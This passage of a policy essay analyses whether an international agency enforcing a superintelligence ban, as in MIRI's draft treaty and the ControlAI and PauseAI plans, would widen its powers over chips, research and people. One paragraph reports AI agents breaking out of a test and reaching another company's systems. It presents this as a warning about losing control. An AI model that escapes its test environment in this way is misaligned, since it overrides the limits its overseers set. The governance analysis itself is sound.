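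The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) and agreed on which methods work. They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power first. The articles include none of these conditions, so a government that wanted to keep the ban could keep adding more. The halt could last for decades. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, suggests that a delay of eighty years "might well be enough".

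### The shrinking hardware limit

Officials would also face steady technical pressure to widen the agency's reach. The limit of 16 chips depends on how long it would take to train a banned model in secret. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Two years would be impractically long for most people trying to break the ban with a hidden cluster of that size.

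If better training methods let researchers train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, the same 16 chips can produce it in eight months instead of two years. To restore the two-year delay, the agency would have to cut the limit to a third, or about 5.3 chips. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year, the limit needed to keep that delay after *t* years is 16 ÷ *g*ᵗ. It reaches one chip when *t* equals ln 16 ÷ ln *g*, which is about 2.5 years at a threefold annual improvement.

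The limit could keep falling after that until it reached home computers. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The agency would therefore have to monitor the stronger home computers once the limit fell to a third of an H100, and the weaker ones once it fell to a tenth.

| Efficiency gain per year | Limit after one year | Time to reach one H100 | Time to reach stronger home computers | Time to reach weaker ones |
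|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 chips | 6.8 years | 9.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 chips | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 chips | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.3 chips | 8 months | 11 months | 1.2 years |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. Scher and colleagues used it in 2025 and again in the conference version of their paper, which appeared in July 2026. The 60-fold rate is the headline figure of a December 2025 post on the MIRI governance team's blog, though the post's title says only that the rate "might" be that high. The post is about "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the computing needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. The 1.5-fold and sixfold rows illustrate slower and faster progress than Ho's estimate.

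At the threefold rate, governments would have a few years to set up inspections before the limit reached single chips, but at the sixtyfold rate, the limit would fall below one chip within the agreement's first year. Hanson's figures for the falling price of using AI suggest similar pressure.

The limit may fall more slowly than the table implies. As with Hanson's figures, the past rates come from years of largely unrestricted research, which the ban would end. The agency could also let a safety margin absorb some of the progress. If the original limit were ten times stricter than necessary, for example, the agency could keep it at 16 chips for about two years at the threefold rate. The table shows only how strict the limit would have to be, but any permanent cut would still need the support of both the United States and China.

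The agency might also be unable to enforce a much lower limit. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Still, they mention 8 chips as a possible future limit. At threefold progress, the agency would need to lower the limit to 8 chips after about eight months. It could then have to either search more private premises or accept that it no longer controlled who could train dangerous models.

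### Limiting research to avoid watching home computers

Scher and colleagues don't want the agency to monitor home computers. They doubt it is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They propose stopping the research that would make such monitoring necessary, although they recognize that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea.

They give three reasons for including research in the ban. The first is the gradual improvement in efficiency that accounts for the figures in the table. The second is the risk of a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would immediately reduce the safe limit from 16 chips to 2.2, perhaps with little warning. The third is that researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that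 needed far less computing, which would make counting chips of little use.

Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making those chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if the work doesn't advance general capabilities. Officials would classify restricted research as either controlled, meaning they monitor it, or banned. States would have to stop people from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

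The definition of restricted research is among the easiest parts of the draft to change. The technical body's research division may modify it, and the Director-General may change its boundaries by emergency order. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI and older, logic-based approaches as fields the agency might add later. It also suggests restricting research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if such hardware threatened verification. Each addition could be reasonable, but together they could bring a large part of computer science under the agency's supervision.

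To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. An agency that expanded its monitoring from the technical staff to the conference attendees would be watching 14 times as many people. The commentary considers extending the monitoring to chip designers and engineers, but suggests that watching their employers might be cheaper.

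With the research limits, the agency would expand into monitoring researchers instead of home computers. Watching 5,000 specialists would affect far fewer people than watching every home computer, but the intrusion would be more serious, because the specialists would lose some of their freedom to study and publish, while computer owners would only have to register a machine. There is a precedent in American law, the "born secret" doctrine, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of it. Whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb.

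The trade would also fail if the research limits worked only partly. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hardware limit would still fall to one chip after about seven years. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may continue despite the ban. The agency could end up monitoring both researchers and small computers, and evidence that its research limits were not fully working would be an argument for making them stricter.

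The agency's mandate could also expand to cover the use of models that developers had already trained. The draft mainly limits training and leaves people free to use existing systems. But a system that could do much of the work of AI research would be dangerous to use as well as to build, and the agency would then have to control its use. Scher and colleagues say that such controls would be more invasive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to require these controls, but that judgement is now over a year old. They also warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments let AI advance before reaching an agreement.

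### Inspections, force and withdrawal

The technical body could directly pause a worrying training run and require owners to switch off chips whose use it couldn't verify. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely. The United States and China would control most of the harsher measures, through the Council or on their own.

The Council's two founding members would also be well protected from its enforcement measures. Short-notice inspections need the Council's consensus, so each founding member could block one on its own territory, while other countries would have no veto. Inspectors may carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country unless the Council changes the number. If the Council finds a violation, it can require a country to accept more monitoring or give up its chips, and it can call for sanctions. Because of the consensus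 rule, it apparently couldn't find either founding member in violation without that member's agreement.

Article XII leaves the most room for expansion. Any member state with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities, whether or not the target has joined the agreement. The attacking state should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in an emergency, and must publicly explain its reasons. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each attack, but the consensus rule could again let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

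Article X adds to the risk by requiring the technical body to pass everything it learns to both countries. Iran has already asked whether attackers could use what IAEA inspectors learn. Under this draft, a country that admitted inspectors would know that their reports went to two governments with the right to attack its data centres.

A country that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other states can still attack it if they find credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, but they think strong barriers are necessary because one departure could restart the race. The barriers also remove one of the usual checks on mandate expansion,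 since members could not credibly threaten to leave if the agency went too far.

The draft covers some ordinary technology from the start. Members need the technical body's authorization to sell non-AI chips to non-members if the chips are made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That threshold dates from around 2011 and covers chips in many everyday electronics. Countries that stayed out could therefore depend on the agency for much of their computing hardware even if its mandate never expanded.

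### The reply on authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They concede that governments could abuse parts of it, including the concentration of AI hardware in a few places, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but mainly argue that the present course is much riskier. The makers of a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could rival. A private company would probably build it, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. One to ten people might control it, with few mechanisms to stop them from making their rule permanent. The agreement would prevent this by stopping superintelligence, and would give governments time to develop institutions that could manage it.

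They also argue that many of the necessary powers already exist. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. It controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. A government that needed new powers to carry out the agreement could limit the danger by sharing control with other countries, defining those powers narrowly and being open about how it used them. Scher and colleagues repeat the whole reply in the conference version.

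The comparison is fair if the realistic alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less useful for judging milder options, such as national licensing, that might reduce both dangers. It is also hard to square with Scher and colleagues' other views. A small group could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues think nobody is on course to achieve this. If, for example, the chance that somebody builds superintelligence without an agreement is 50 percent, and the chance that it then obeys its makers is 10 percent, the risk of such a dictatorship is at most 5 percent, while the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence is 45 percent. On those assumptions, the agreement's main benefit is preventing extinction, and it could be worth having even if it made tyranny somewhat more likely.

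The argument that governments already have these powers is weaker, because a government that already watches its citizens may be more likely to misuse a new reason to do so. The treaty text also contains only some of the safeguards. Council members share control, Article VIII limits research restrictions to work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and states must publicly explain their attacks. But the articles set few limits on domestic surveillance. They require proportionate penalties for illegal research, but only states may open a dispute, so a researcher who thought officials had wrongly classified her work could only ask them to reconsider.

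### The ControlAI and PauseAI proposals

Two campaign groups have proposed shorter sets of rules. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is a plan for national regulators rather than a global agency. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second, about that of 100 H100s, would also need a licence. So would firms that built applications on a licensed model, though their approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities.

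ControlAI's prohibitions apply more widely than its licences, because they also cover models below the thresholds. They forbid systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that developers can't show to be safe, and systems that can escape their assigned environment. They also prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, this could cover a programmer who used a chatbot to help write a small image-recognition program. The regulator would therefore have to decide which violations to pursue, and it could widen its work considerably by enforcing the existing words more strictly.

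A safety board would set the thresholds and could order developers to shut down models. The regulator could also revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. The proposal describes this arrangement as flexible but doesn't explain who could overrule the board or how a developer could appeal. If the board lowered the data-centre threshold to keep pace with efficiency tripling each year, the threshold would fall to a single H100 in just over four years.

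PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN members and an international agency modelled on the IAEA. The proposal would forbid training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless developers could guarantee its safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above the 10²⁵-operation limit, according to MIRI.

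The capability test needs no revision as training becomes more efficient, since it would cover a small model that performed as well as a large one. But officials would have to predict what a model could do before it was trained. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but settled on counting operations because nobody can make such predictions with confidence. A cautious official could use the test to refuse almost any promising project.

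| | MIRI draft | ControlAI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | International body under the United States and China | National regulators | International agency |
| Main training limit | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | Licence above 10²⁵ operations | Ban above GPT-4's level unless safe |
| Rules for smaller projects | Approval above 10²² operations; research limits | Bans on dangerous capabilities at any size | Approval above a set size, for example 1 billion parameters |
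| Who changes the limits | Technical body, subject to veto; Director-General for thirty days | A safety board | Not specified |
| End of the restrictions | No date; no conditions in the articles | Not specified | When safety and democratic control are possible, perhaps never |

PauseAI would also let the list of dangerous capabilities that block a model's release change over time, but does not specify who would change it. It anticipates the shrinking hardware limit too, and warns that people might one day train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. To delay this, it suggests limiting the publication of efficient algorithms and holding back advances in chip design and manufacturing and in quantum computing. It compares the ban on publishing algorithms to existing bans on illegal pornography, which governments enforce against individuals as well as companies.

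## How far the record carries over to an AI ban agency

An AI ban agency would inspect facilities, as the IAEA does, and rely on private firms to carry out its rules, as FATF does. Under some drafts it would also act against particular people and companies, as the 1267 committee does. But it would differ from all three bodies in features that shaped their growth, so their histories are only a partial guide.

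| Feature | IAEA safeguards | FATF | 1267 committee | AI ban agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clear is the target? | Clear: nuclear material | Vague: money with a criminal source or purpose | Vague: links to certain groups | Clear for chips and operations, vague for "superintelligence" |
| How fast does the technology change? | Slowly | Slowly, until virtual assets | Hardly matters | Very fast |
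| Who can veto growth? | Each state, over new access to its own territory | Any member, but no outsider | The Security Council's five permanent members | The United States and China, in the MIRI draft |
| Does it target private persons? | No | Indirectly, through banks | Yes | Yes: chip owners and researchers |
| Would one missed violation be catastrophic? | Possibly, if a state built a bomb | No | No, though people could die in an attack | Yes, according to supporters of a ban |

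The IAEA has inspected more and more places, but its inspectors still look for nuclear activity, partly because nuclear material is easy to identify. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave unique traces, which inspectors can detect in tiny amounts. Nobody can tell by examining money whether it will pay for a crime, and FATF expanded from drug money to terrorism, weapons and tax crimes. An AI ban agency would start by counting the operations in a training run. It would probably add few new subjects while that count was a good guide to danger, and expand more as FATF did once it was not.

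Faster technical change would put more pressure on an AI ban agency to expand its mandate. On Ho's estimate, the computing needed for a given language model falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation has worked best in stable industries and against concrete harms, and worse against broad fears. Concrete examples of AI escaping control now exist. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* But those agents were not superintelligent, so officials who based rules on the incident would still have to guess what a more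 capable system might do.

The United States and China would each have a veto. As rivals, they would seldom agree to expand the agency in ordinary times, but either could stop the other from undoing an expansion they had both approved. Smaller members could not block anything. *Who watches the watchers*, a study that began at an AI safety hackathon, suggests that this imbalance is common. It scored 128 arms-control agreements on how much access they gave inspectors, how much they burdened the inspected parties, and how far those parties could challenge findings. Access and burden rose almost together, while the power to challenge findings lagged behind. Agreements between two parties had the strictest inspections, and those with many parties gave members more consultation but weaker inspection. The MIRI draft could subject smaller countries to strict inspections and give them little say.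 However, the scores record only which rules exist, not how often anyone used them.

Targeting private persons makes it easier to add targets, because a company or a researcher can't retaliate as a state can. But private persons can sue, as Kadi did. Private firms can also widen a rule on their own. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, although no official had decided to cut off Americans. A cloud company that couldn't tell forbidden customers from permitted ones might likewise refuse both.

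Fear of missing one catastrophic project would increase the agency's coercive power more than any other factor. FATF's members can tolerate some money laundering because no single transaction will end civilization. Supporters of an AI ban think one undetected project could kill everyone. If they are right, an inspection that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, out of a population of eight billion. By that reasoning, almost any search would seem justified, even repeated searches of an innocent laboratory. Officials who accepted this reasoning would have no reason to stop searching, so the founders would have to set limits in advance.

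### Whether inspectors could find dangerous AI

Afina and Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, doubt that the nuclear model would work for AI. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials, so states can control the weapons by controlling the materials. AI is essentially software with many uses, and people can copy open-source models freely. Afina and Lewis prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for AI products, along with an international body that gathers evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology.

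In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that states were unlikely to create an IAEA for AI because the technology's spread is hard to control. Muhammad Amir made a related argument that year in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He would keep some tools of nuclear diplomacy, such as declared limits and crisis hotlines, but thinks the means of enforcement won't carry over. His main example is China's response to American restrictions on advanced chips. Within a year of tighter controls, the Chinese firm SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone that the controls were meant to keep it from making. This is strong evidence that a determined government can get round export controls, but weaker evidence about a ban that China had joined, since the Chinese government would then, at least in principle,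 be helping to find secret projects.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage takes the opposite view on hardware. He thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, and one Dutch company, ASML, hold key positions in making advanced chips, while nine countries already have nuclear weapons.

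*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Of the three she discusses at length, Krawec rates a shared database of public information as the most feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, photographs and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then check them by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. The second tool, fuller voluntary reports from developers, would need the companies' cooperation. She rates a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre as the least feasible, because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it. That obstacle is political, since a data centre operator can count chips as easily as a fuel plant can weigh uranium.

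Scale explains much of the disagreement. Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, but thinks the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. He is probably right about today's largest projects, but Afina and Lewis's view would become more accurate as cheaper training made it possible to build dangerous systems on smaller machines. Their Chatham House argument is therefore a reason both to doubt that a ban would work and to expect that an agency that kept trying to enforce one would have to expand.

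### Whether the agency would be too weak

Calls for an international inspectorate have continued in 2026, though none of the following proposes a ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a body similar to the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the UN to have technical staff to examine the laboratories' work. British and American institutes already test new models by agreement with the companies, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. In November, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

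Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, finds in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) that when states break the rules, existing inspectorates can establish the facts but depend on powerful governments to act on them. Sanctions brought Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the United States left it in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and by November the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

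Wasil still values inspectors, because governments need facts they can trust. He expects states' compliance to rise and fall with their politics, so he thinks an agreement should buy time for safety research rather than delay advanced AI permanently. A joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do that research. Many ban advocates want a halt that lasts until the problem is solved, however long that takes, but Wasil's cases suggest that few agreements would last that long.

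Brundage makes a related argument from the attacks on Iran. He thinks an IAEA for AI would need access to large data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and that reputation, and few people doubted its main findings about Iran, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran anyway. Inspectors also face what he calls a "last mile" problem. In Iran, they could measure how much uranium the country had enriched but not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. In AI, inspectors might know where every large data centre was and still not know that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed automated research.

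An AI ban agency might also have very little time to act. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If the agency had to wait for its Council to meet, it would act too late to stop a danger that moved that fast. Its supporters would therefore have a good argument for constant monitoring and for permission to switch off chips before explaining why.

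A weak agency can still expand, even though Wasil and Brundage are persuasive on why such bodies struggle to enforce their rules. FATF has no legal power over anyone, yet it expanded more than the IAEA did. Weakness may even encourage some kinds of growth, since an agency can use each failure as a reason to ask for more power. A weak agency can also leave coercion to governments, which have armies and fewer procedural limits. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance.

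Brundage hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors with the final steps of verification. If they could, they would also remove a budget limit that restrained earlier inspectorates. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Uppsala University, 2026), and its flat budget has forced it to choose among them. An agency with cheap automated auditors could watch many thousands of sites without hiring anyone, so member states could no longer rely on a tight budget to keep it small.

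### Whether the agency would control speech

The Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, fears an agency that is too strong. Its *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* responds to a proposal by Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford. Marcus and Reuel wanted an international AI agency that would, among other things, develop tools against misinformation and consider how to penalize people who spread it widely.

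Governments would impose any penalties under that proposal, but the Reason Foundation argues that this would make the agency more useful to a censor, because a president who wanted to silence a critic could say that neutral international experts had judged the critic's claims false. It adds that generative AI has countless users whose purposes nobody can list in advance, so enforcement would mean watching ordinary people.

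The concern that governments could use an international body's authority for their own ends has a precedent. Uganda and Türkiye both used FATF's rules as a pretext for restricting civil society groups, although FATF had not asked them to.

But Marcus and Reuel's agency would have a very different job from an AI ban agency. Officials who count the operations in a training run don't need to decide what is true. The Reason Foundation itself contrasts Marcus and Reuel's proposal with the IAEA, whose goals it calls finite and measurable. A ban agency would be more likely to restrict speech through its rules on research, since the MIRI draft would stop people from publishing or teaching some methods. Those rules would apply to what scientists say about algorithms, and the agency or its members would have to go further to restrict political speech, for instance by treating criticism of the ban as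 help for illegal developers.

The American government made a broader version of the argument in 2026. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. He warned that centralizing control in the name of safety makes AI more likely to become a tool of tyranny, and argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. Kratsios gave no example of an international agency that had become tyrannical, and the same speech promoted exports of American AI. But his position matters whatever his reasons, because an agency that needed American consent could not gain powers that such a government opposed. The same government does not refuse all cooperation, however. It endorsed the summit's declaration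 along with 91 countries and organizations, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

In *The Anti-AI Movement is Pushing World Government*, the conservative commentator Daniel Greenfield goes further and accuses AI safety groups of using alarm to push for world government. Much of the piece attacks the groups' motives, but it also quotes a plan from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to Greenfield, the coalition wants a global organization with exclusive control over dangerous AI research, created through a process that would be "extensible" to climate, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and "our digital public sphere". Greenfield takes the last phrase to mean internet censorship. The words alone don't establish that, but they do show that some advocates openly want a wider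 mandate. The MIRI draft contains nothing similar, so this is a reason to examine who writes the founding treaty and what they put in it.

### From growth to tyranny

An agency's growth can be a weak warning of tyranny, though critics often treat it as a warning. In a made-up example, 5 percent of enforcement regimes turn oppressive, 95 percent of those expand first, and 80 percent of the harmless ones expand too. A regime that expands then has about a 6 percent chance of turning oppressive, barely above the 5 percent for all regimes.

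Out of 2,000 regimes, 100 would turn oppressive, and 95 of those would expand. Of the 1,900 harmless regimes, 1,520 would also expand. That makes 1,615 expanding regimes, of which 95 would turn oppressive. Seeing a regime expand would therefore raise the estimated chance that it turns oppressive from 5 percent to 5.9 percent.

A failure to expand would be more informative. Of the 385 regimes that stayed the same size, only 5 (1.3 percent) would turn oppressive.

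These results depend mainly on what share of harmless regimes expand. Seeing an expansion would raise the estimate to 11 percent if that share were 40 percent instead of 80, and to 20 percent if it were 20 percent. The IAEA, FATF and the 1267 committee all expanded without becoming tyrannies, which suggests the share is high, but they are well known partly because they expanded. The share also depends on the kind of expansion. Honest officials and aspiring tyrants would both lower the chip limit as training became cheaper, so a lower limit is almost no evidence of which of them is in charge.

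Abolishing independent review would be much more alarming. Suppose that 60 percent of the regimes that turn oppressive first take away people's right to challenge decisions before a court or an independent reviewer, and that only 5 percent of harmless regimes do so. Of the 2,000 regimes, 60 oppressive ones and 95 harmless ones would abolish review. The chance of oppression after such a step would be 60 out of 155, or about 39 percent. These percentages are also invented, but it is reasonable to assume that harmless regimes would rarely abolish review, since an agency has little need to do so in order to count chips.

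An agency that closes its appeals office should worry critics more than one that is slow to open it. The 1267 sanctions list operated for almost ten years before the Security Council created an independent reviewer, and listed people's rights improved afterwards.

The loss of members' vetoes is harder to interpret. It would be a serious warning if the agency could adopt new powers over the objections of states whose consent it previously needed, especially if those states could no longer withhold money or leave. But a change that let a majority repeal old powers would also remove a veto, and it would make the agency easier to control. Losing a veto can also be harmless. The OPCW did not become oppressive after Western governments got round Russia's veto by asking the OPCW's members to let inspectors name attackers.

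Other telling signs would be secret evidence, a director whom nobody could dismiss, or penalties for journalists and politicians who had nothing to do with AI training. Several signs would be stronger evidence than one, unless they had a common cause. For example, a single emergency law might close the appeals office and suspend the vetoes, and counting these as two independent warnings would overstate the danger.

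### Predictions by type of expansion

Suppose states founded an agency on terms like those of the MIRI draft, and it operated for ten years. The percentages that follow are judgements based on the cases, since nobody has measured how often such agencies expand.

**Technical scope.** There is about an 85 percent chance that the agency would lower a computing limit or restrict a new field of research. Confidence is high because training methods that need less computing would create pressure to tighten the rules whoever ran the agency, and because FATF repeatedly added subjects despite its tiny staff. The prediction would fail if the ban nearly stopped progress in training methods, or if the United States and China quarrelled too badly to agree on anything.

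**Targets.** There is about a 70 percent chance that the agency would also come to cover many more people and firms than at the start, as FATF and the 1267 committee both did. Lowering the chip limit would automatically bring in smaller owners. Confidence is moderate because governments might stop before the limit reached home computers. Covering those would make searches expensive and unpopular, and Scher and colleagues themselves oppose going that far.

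**Duration.** The MIRI draft has no end date, so the ban would not need renewal. If the founders did set an end date within the ten years, there is about a 75 percent chance that states would renew the ban. FATF's members renewed its mandate every time and then made it permanent, and NPT members extended their treaty indefinitely at the first opportunity. Confidence is moderate here too, because Russia ended the North Korea panel with one veto, and China or the United States could end an AI ban in the same way. The ban could also collapse before its end date if either country left, as the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

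**Coercive power.** The chance that the agency itself would gain a major new power to punish or seize property is lower, about 25 percent. The IAEA's power to punish has hardly changed since 1957, and the OPCW gained only the right to accuse. Confidence in this estimate is low because the largest increases in the three main cases followed shocks that few people predicted. If investigators found a secret project close to superintelligence, the chance would probably rise above 50 percent.

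Abuse by national governments is more likely. There is about a 65 percent chance that at least one member would use laws passed for the ban against people who posed no danger from AI, such as opposition groups or academics it found troublesome. Governments did this with rules against terrorist financing, and a ban with many members would give some of the same governments the same opportunity. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because an AI law would offer fewer pretexts than a financial one, since few opposition groups own a large cluster of chips, while almost all have a bank account.
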